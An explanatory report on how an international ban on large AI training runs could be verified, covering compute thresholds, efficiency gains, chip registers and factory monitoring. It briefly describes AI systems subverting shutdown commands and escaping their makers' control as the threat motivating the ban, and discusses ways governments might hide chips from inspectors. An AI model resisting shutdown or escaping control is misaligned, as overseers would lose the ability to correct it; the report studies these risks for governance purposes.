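# How a ban on large AI training runs could be inspected, enforced and reopened

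## What the ban would forbid and what must be checked

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several groups want governments to forbid anyone from building it, at least until researchers know how to do so safely. They mainly worry about loss of control, meaning that a system more capable than its makers, with goals they did not intend, could permanently take power from people or kill them. Under the most detailed proposal, governments would forbid any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and inspectors would monitor the chips capable of such a run. As of December 2026 no such ban is in force, so anyone judging how one would work must rely on draft texts and the record of older arms treaties.

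### Training, post-training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. To train a model, developers start with random parameter values, give the network a stretch of text, and measure how badly it guesses what follows. The software then uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each parameter to improve the guess, and changes each one slightly. It repeats this process across trillions of words.

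That first long phase is called pre-training. It produces a model that can continue a text but is awkward to use, so developers follow it with post-training, which also changes the parameters. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. During inference, when someone uses the finished model, the chips only compute an output from an input, and the parameters stay the same.

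*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting, which uses the parameters without changing them. Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training and falls under a lower limit. The drafters chose this rule because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded their proposed limit, and the parameters of many were free to download. Inspectors could not recall those models, so the drafters settled for stopping people from modifying them heavily.

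Training an AI model consists of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter for each word-piece of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion word-pieces therefore takes about 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, the yardstick in the MIRI draft, has a rated speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s, and the length of a run is its total computation divided by the combined speed of the chips. Take 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft sets its prohibition threshold. Sixteen H100s would need two years at full rated speed, while 10,000 of them would need 28 hours. (Real runs fall well short of the rated speed. If they reach half of it, both times double.)

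### Why the limit counts computation

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, since those are what people fear. They do not, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Testing it afterwards is too late for their purpose, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which requires far more intrusive policing.

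Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts. A large run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use a great deal of power. An inspector who can account for the chips has some idea of what anyone could train.

Training computation is an imperfect proxy for capability because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation. The MIRI drafters use one estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. A fixed limit would therefore permit steadily stronger models, so their treaty restricts research as well as training. They also worry about "reasoning" models, which gain ability by using more computation at inference, which a limit on training does not cover.

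### What each proposal forbids

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, is a single sentence calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that the statement is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. It is best read as a statement of aims, since it proposes no limit on computation, no inspectors and no way to recognise a breach.

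A 2026 US bill sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad.

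The sponsors' definition is much easier to meet than the Statement's. It covers AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such performance, and separately any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the first part describes models on sale today. The summary also gives no figure for computation, so under it a breach would depend on somebody's judgement of what a model can do.

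The MIRI draft also defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI that could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to check only how much computation went into a model and whether anyone approved it.

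Governments that signed would forbid all training runs above the prohibition threshold, apart from specific exemptions. For runs between that threshold and a lower monitoring threshold, developers would have to declare the run in advance, get approval and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would stay free of oversight. Owners of more than a small cluster of AI chips would have to keep them at declared sites, meaning data centres that the inspectors know about and can enter. Governments would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could exempt work it judged safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology.

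### Who would run the MIRI treaty

The draft creates an Executive Council and a technical body. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and can admit others. Its proactive decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Going by that article alone, either government could block a challenge inspection on its own soil.

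The Coalition Technical Body is the inspectorate. A Director-General heads it for a four-year term, renewable once, and the council can recall him or her. Its divisions track chips, verify how they are used, oversee the research controls and combine incoming information. The body proposes changes to definitions and limits. In an emergency, the Director-General can change a limit immediately, and the change can stand for thirty days before the council has to agree.

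Scher and colleagues defend concentrating power in Washington and Beijing as realistic. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a treaty is quicker to amend when few parties have to approve it. Neither country would have to trust the common inspectorate. Each would monitor the other with its own satellites, signals interception and other "national technical means", and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve any run in the monitored band. Taiwan is a difficult case because it produces most of the world's AI chips and its status is in dispute. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model, since Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States.

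### Where the politics stands

None of this is close to adoption. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still write in the July conference version of their paper that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Donald Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident. According to the fact sheet, the two leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.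 This could confuse readers, because the phrase here covers AI in general, including today's products, so an agreement about "SI" is not an agreement about superintelligence. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept the ordinary term in its report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, quickly set a limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Trump as publicly rejecting guardrails while the two governments discussed them.

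The follow-up has been modest. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that he announced after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still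 gave November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two governments have announced nothing that limits training runs or obliges either of them to count chips. The MIRI drafters imagine reaching their treaty gradually, starting with confidence-building and transparency, and an incident channel could be a step of that kind. But Kratsios has ruled out such a treaty.

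The best argument against a ban is that it would hold back careful developers while those who cheat carried on. Bessent made a related point in November, when he said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project succeeding against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. But they argue that a lead protects nobody, because no one knows how to make such a system reliably pursue its makers' goals, and one that escapes control endangers the country that built it as much as its rivals. They think even a 10% chance of extinction is reason enough to stop. Anyone who thinks the winner of the race could control what it had built has good reason to prefer the lead. Those who doubt it should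 prefer a ban with some cheating to an open race, though they will still need to know how much cheating to expect.

### Whether the declarations are true and whether they are complete

Inspection under the MIRI draft starts from what governments declare. Each government has 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, with serial numbers where available, and must then update it at least every 90 days. Before any run above the monitoring threshold, it must also give inspectors an estimate of the total FLOP and access to the training code and data. Inspectors then have to check these declarations for what nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness.

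To check a declaration, an inspector can visit the declared site, count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register, and ask for evidence of what the chips have been computing. The last step is the hard one, because the same chips can do both training and inference and look the same from outside whichever they are doing.

To check that the register is complete, inspectors have to look for undeclared sites without knowing where they might be. They have to rely on sales records, electricity use, satellite images, informants, and short-notice inspections where something looks wrong. A failed search is weaker evidence than a chip count that matches the register, because it may mean either that there is nothing to find or that nobody looked in the right place. A government could also register every chip it owns and still leave a training run off its list, so inspectors have to check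 that both the hardware and the training runs are fully declared.

Leaving even a small share of a country's chips undeclared can matter a great deal. Suppose a country owns a million H100-equivalents (units of computing capacity equal to one H100) and declares 99% of them. The other 10,000, if wired together and running at half their rated speed, could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They therefore reject plans that would track only newly made chips, and want governments to find the ones already sold.

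## Setting the limit and keeping it up to date

A limit on training computation works only if a developer and an inspector get about the same total for the same run. They can calculate that total from the design of the model or from the chips that trained it.

### Two ways to count a training run

Starting from the model, the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each word-piece, or token, gives:

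training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer multiplies once by every parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.67 trillion tokens therefore uses 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.67 × 10¹², or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Starting from the chips, the formula is:

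training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. They lose the rest largely while waiting for data from memory or from each other. An H100 is rated at about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, 390 H100s running for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) perform 390 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2.59 × 10⁶ operations, which again comes to about 10²⁴.

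*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, suggests checking the compute implied by a model's size and training data against the compute implied by chip use. Suppose a developer declares a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the site's records show 390 H100s busy for 30 days. Both can be true only if the chips ran at 15% of their rated speed. The developer may have run the cluster inefficiently, but an inspector would want to know whether the chips were also doing other work.

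Both counts can be wrong. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so entering the full number in the formula overstates the computation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts before it learns from them, and the formula leaves out the computation used to write them if the developer enters only the text that the model learned from. The chip count includes that computation, but it depends on utilisation, which someone has to measure. If an inspector assumes 30% utilisation when the true figure is 60%, the count will miss half the computation.

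### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues set three limits on training and limit clusters outside declared sites to 16 H100-equivalents. The times below assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they consider realistic but optimistic.

| Training computation | What happens above it | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept monitoring | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours |
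| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run at all, apart from exemptions | 2 years | 11.7 days |

The cluster limit and the training limits only make sense together, because nobody monitors a group of 16 H100s and its owner could use it for training. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (November 2025), the owner could reach the monitoring threshold in a week. The paper treats this as a minor concern because models of that size have so far looked harmless. Reaching the prohibition threshold would take two years of continuous running. The paper describes such a run as unprecedentedly long and says that someone might notice it.

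The fit is worse for the middle limit. An owner of 16 unwatched H100s could download a powerful, publicly available model and train it further with more than 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. That would break the treaty, but the cluster's small size would not make it impractical.

The drafters count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in one building are over the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to go over by accident.

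The drafters set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly below the computation used to train some strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. A run at the limit would have cost around a million dollars. MIRI does not claim to know that this limit is safe. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, so adopting the limit means gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to build one with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty starts. MIRI argues for a low limit because setting it too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would deprive the world of some useful AI.

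### Thresholds in existing law

Several laws already use training computation to decide which models to scrutinize, but their thresholds are much higher than the MIRI prohibition threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the MIRI figure. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold as California, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Both take effect at the start of 2027.

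According to Erben and colleagues' summary, the EU law requires providers above the threshold to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The state laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws forbids a training run, so California's number and MIRI's serve different purposes. The hundredfold gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that California's legislators think 10²⁴ FLOP is safe and MIRI thinks it is not. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. A regulator has to raise that kind of threshold as developers build larger models, whereas a government that wants to hold capability below a fixed level has to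 lower its threshold as algorithms improve.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, recommends treating the threshold as a filter that triggers closer examination. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter has to fill in some forms, whereas a ban would prevent anyone from building that model.

### What counts towards the total

How much training fits under a limit depends on rules that look like bookkeeping.

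**Number format.** Chips can do more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, developers could switch to 8-bit numbers and fit twice as many operations under the limit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10²⁴ 8-bit operations therefore counts in full. If they convert by bit length, as they do when measuring chip capacity, a run of 6 × 10²³ 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the limit.

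**Split runs.** The draft's definitions apply each limit to a single run and include no explicit rule for adding runs together. Read literally, they would let a developer train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then give it ten more rounds of training with 10²³ FLOP each, for twice the permitted total. Inspectors could stop this at a declared site, because each round is above the monitoring threshold and needs their approval. They could not stop rounds of just under 10²² FLOP this way, because those need no approval, and about a hundred of them would also add up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

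The obvious fix is to keep a running total for each model, so that each new round of training adds to the computation already used to produce its parameters. European law comes close to this by referring to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train a model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model unless a clear rule excludes it. An inspectorate would still need rules for awkward cases, such as when a developer trains several models separately and then merges their parameters.

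**Old models.** California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted a covered model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The MIRI limit for further training of old models is far stricter, at 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the limit allows 2.5% more training compute.

Even this small percentage of extra computation could produce a much better model, because post-training can be very efficient. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 review of AI efficiency research for Epoch AI, lists an estimate that individual post-training techniques usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation would. It puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics tests. The allowance also becomes more generous the longer governments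 wait, because it applies to whatever models exist when the treaty starts.

Developers often train a model on synthetic data, such as text that another model wrote. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the computation. People who count training computation usually leave out the teacher's share, so their totals understate the computation that went into the student.

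Generating synthetic data uses a model's parameters without changing them, so on a plain reading of the MIRI draft, that computation doesn't count toward the limit. EU guidance does count it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The omission is less serious for a ban if developers use only simple distillation, because the student can't surpass the best teacher available, and the treaty already allows the old models that would serve as teachers. But developers can also generate data, select the best of it and train on that, which may let a model surpass its teacher. In the monitored band, inspectors see all the training data and code, so they could count the computation behind synthetic data or refuse the run, but nobody would check runs below 10²² FLOP.

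### How quickly the limit loosens

Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could after two years produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start. Small clusters would become more dangerous at the same pace, since a job that needed 16 H100s at the start would need fewer than two after two years.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, which considered only pre-training. Most newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with the least computation and draws a line through them to see how fast the requirement fell. The median line shows a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted towards the lines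 the author trusts shows a 60-fold fall. The author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 200.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. Its main method gives a sixfold yearly gain, and its alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold gains. In the February 2026 review, Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his answer might vary from day to day.

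*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from February 2026, cites three sources that support the lower figure, putting the gain at roughly three- or fourfold. One is the 2024 study itself and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so their agreement is weaker support for the draft's assumption than it appears.

These estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training computation secret, and tests become too easy within a year or two, so researchers fit trend lines to a handful of points. One such line implied a gain of 30,000-fold per year. Statistical models can work with fewer points, but they rely on more assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and Epoch AI reports a criticism that this could make the study's estimate up to nine times too fast.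 Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Still, a gain of several times a year is hard to deny. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training computation as GPT-3, its 2020 model, and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. This implies a gain of two- to fivefold per year.

The table shows how much depends on the rate. The last column uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest training runs in late 2025.

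| Yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after two years | Time until it matches a run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9 years |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 2.7 years |
| 20× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 years |

All of these rates come from a period when developers were free to do research and used more computation every year. There are good reasons to expect slower gains under a ban.

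One reason is that some improvements bring large gains only in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A better balance between model size and training data accounts for most of the rest. The transformer's advantage over the older network was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, and it seems to keep growing with scale. Developers who moved to larger runs therefore made gains they would not have made at a fixed size. The paper puts the yearly gain at 10²³ FLOP at only 2.2-fold, but that figure is an extrapolation, since the largest experiments used 10¹⁸ FLOP. The paper also relies on other people's estimates of the effect of better data, which may well account for most of the recent progress.

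Distillation supports the same conclusion. Models trained with less compute catch up quickly partly because they can learn from models trained with more, and a ban would stop the supply of new and better models to learn from.

The main reason to fear faster gains is that AI systems increasingly do AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether this could accelerate progress without additional chips or human researchers. In the model, progress accelerates only if the range of research tasks AI systems can do and the amount they get done per unit of computation both grow fast enough. The paper finds that the range of tasks is probably growing fast enough and that efficiency is at the borderline, so progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency gains, for which published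 estimates differ by a factor of ten.

A ban like MIRI's would leave chips running for inference, as in his scenario. But it would also limit training computation, and his model includes no such limits, so the 49% is probably too high for that case. The draft also restricts research on more efficient training, whether people or machines do it.

For runs in the monitored band, that restriction means developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so declared runs should stay close to the methods in use when the treaty started. The threefold or tenfold gain would then apply in full only to the period before the treaty started. In November 2025, MIRI expected that a treaty might be one or two years away. A year has passed since, and at Ho's rate a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now achieve what took 10²⁵ FLOP then.

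After the treaty starts, the monitoring threshold is the weaker point. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, so nobody checks which techniques they use. If illicit research continued to make training ten times more efficient each year, the largest unmonitored run would match the initial capability of a run at the prohibition threshold after two years. If efficiency tripled each year, this would take a little over four years.

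### Are 16 chips too few, and is computation the right measure?

A critic could argue that the 16-chip allowance is too low. Models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations have not caused a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to perform that many. Even if algorithms became ten times better, 64 H100s would still need 25 years to produce a comparable model. A limit of 64 would spare many universities and small companies from moving their chips to a declared site.

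The reply is that the drafters want to make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP impractical, not to keep people 25 years away from the largest existing models. 64 H100s could finish a run of that size in six months. The objection is therefore about the prohibition threshold. Someone who thinks 10²⁵ FLOP is safe can allow 160 unmonitored H100s, and a run at that threshold would still take two years. The critic's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is also small, since Ho thinks it may represent a single year of progress.

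A more awkward objection is that dangerous training might need too little computation for inspectors to catch. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues mention that the limit might have to fall to eight. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for a superintelligence, a single H100 could train one in 28 hours and no limit on clusters would help. A ban on large runs depends on dangerous training continuing to need a great deal of computation. Nobody has shown that it will, although every leading model so far has needed that much.

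The other common criticism is that computation predicts risk poorly. More training computation reliably reduces a model's errors in predicting text, but nobody can tell from a given reduction what the model will be able to do. Abilities sometimes appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps appear because answers are scored only as right or wrong, which hides smooth improvement in the underlying skill. Even if they are right, a model that can design a working weapon is dangerous however gradually it gained that skill.

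Erben and colleagues add that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened because models now improve through longer reasoning during inference, synthetic data and frequent updates. Erben and colleagues still consider training computation the best measure available before a model exists, since the alternatives are harder to estimate in advance or to verify from outside.

MIRI accepts most of this criticism and argues that it supports a lower limit, because a cautious government should leave a wide margin if computation is a rough guide. MIRI also expects computation to become a more reliable guide under a ban, because algorithms and data would change less. That is plausible for declared runs, but a model from before the treaty could still become more dangerous without further training if someone found a better way to prompt it.

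The margin may also have shrunk. When MIRI proposed the 10²⁴ limit a year ago, it judged that the leading models, which had used far more compute, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Models have improved considerably since then.

### Changing the limit

Nobody can be sure of the right limits, so Scher and colleagues include a procedure for technical revision, which changes the limits without lifting the ban. The inspectorate can require tests of any model from a declared run. Its own officials conduct the tests, at its facilities or at monitored sites, and governments may receive a summary but get no access to other people's models. The officials would look for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, and could check the training data for signs that a model was being prepared for something like automated AI research. They would also track new ways of getting better performance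 from old models. If a run of 10²³ FLOP produced a model that would previously have taken 10²⁴, they would know the limits needed to come down.

These tests can detect progress that spreads into ordinary practice, but they are unlikely to detect a secret project, because a developer who has found a forbidden technique will not use it in a run that inspectors are watching. A year of reassuring results would therefore be weak evidence that no such project exists.

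When the results show that a change is needed, the Director-General proposes one to the Executive Council. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General instead uses the thirty-day emergency power, after which any council member can veto the change. The emergency power covers both the permitted cluster size and the training limits.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a 15-member council 24 hours to seek consensus on a change to the limits before it decides by majority. That version also treats a monitored run as approved if the inspectorate does not respond within 30 days, whereas the current version requires American and Chinese inspectors to both agree in writing.

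Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, and it does protect against a vote to raise the limit. But the limit also loosens without a vote as algorithms improve, and a government that wants to leave it alone can then veto a cut. Suppose tests show a tenfold gain in efficiency and the Director-General cuts the prohibition threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. If either Washington or Beijing objects, the threshold returns to 10²⁴ a month later, and a training run of that size can now achieve what took 10²⁵ FLOP when the two governments agreed to the limit.

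Negotiators could reverse this by having the limits fall by a set factor every year unless the council agreed to hold them. If the limits fell threefold each year, the prohibition threshold would drop to about 10²² FLOP after four years, which is today's monitoring threshold. The permitted cluster would shrink from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one after three years, so inspectors would have to account for individual chips.

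## Counting the chips and keeping the register true

Limits on training computation are hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than trying to find secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so many small data centres could replace one large one, but the chips all come from a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and find a register of chip locations in seven of them. Only the MIRI draft would also gather the chips into monitored buildings.

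### Building the register

Each government also has to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into a declared site during the 120 days before its register is due. It must then update the register at least every 90 days. The register has to describe how the chips are wired together, because the wiring affects whether they can train a model jointly.

A government would first order owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with sales records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. If the records showed that a university had bought 64 H100s but it had reported only 40, officials would ask where the other 24 were. The university may have sold them or put them in storage, but 24 chips in one place would have to be reported.

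A few years of records would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the last two years' sales make up 84% of all the AI computing power ever sold.

The records are less useful once chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server builders and a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider it impractical to follow every chip through that network. They warn that sellers can forge documents, and they expect paperwork checks to catch only unsophisticated cheats.

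Scher and colleagues would therefore also pay owners to declare their chips. A government could buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a declared site. It could also buy broken chips, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could generally stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move. International inspectors would accompany the larger shipments.

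The drafters' timetable runs past the treaty's deadline. Under an appendix, authorities would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the clusters between 16 and 100, but the treaty itself allows only 120 days. Large sites hold most of the chips, so the register would cover most computing power long before it covered most clusters. Still, a government trying hard to comply could be in breach for well over a year, and inspectors would have trouble telling it from one that was stalling. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the staged deadlines into the treaty. The drafters mention this option but warn that the extra time would also help a government trying to hide chips.

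Once the register exists, governments have to give 14 days' notice before moving any registered chip, and the inspectorate has to approve the move. Inspectors may watch it. In an emergency, such as a fire, the owner can move the chips first and the inspectorate checks afterwards.

A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap and keep them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would scrap about 450 a year, enough for 28 clusters of 16. A company replacing a whole generation of hardware would scrap far more.

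### Following new chips from the factory

The two main parts of an AI chip are the processor, which a factory prints on a silicon wafer, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A packaging plant joins the two, and another company builds the result into a server. The MIRI draft would have inspectors follow the parts from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installs the chip at a declared site.

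Inspectors could check each production step against the one before. Suppose each chip needs eight memory stacks and a packaging plant receives 80,000 stacks. If the plant ships 9,000 chips, it has used 72,000 stacks and must show inspectors the other 8,000, whether as stock or as scrap. Inspectors would need to count rejected parts as carefully as finished goods, because a factory could record good parts as defective and package them elsewhere.

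The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories, weigh the larger vehicles that left and sometimes x-ray them. A missile needs a large vehicle, but someone could carry an AI chip out in a bag, so chip inspectors would have to work inside the plant.

Inspectors would have few plants to watch. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at scale for leading chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. The draft would require them to stop production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

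China has been building a supply chain of its own, but its output is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites estimates from another think tank, the Institute for Progress, that put Huawei's 2026 output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, against 6.89 million for the United States. (The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip, considerably faster than the H100.)

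Although 62,000 chips is a negligible share of world production, it would fill almost 4,000 clusters of 16, even if each chip were only as fast as an H100. Watching TSMC and ASML would not reveal chips that Chinese companies made entirely in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

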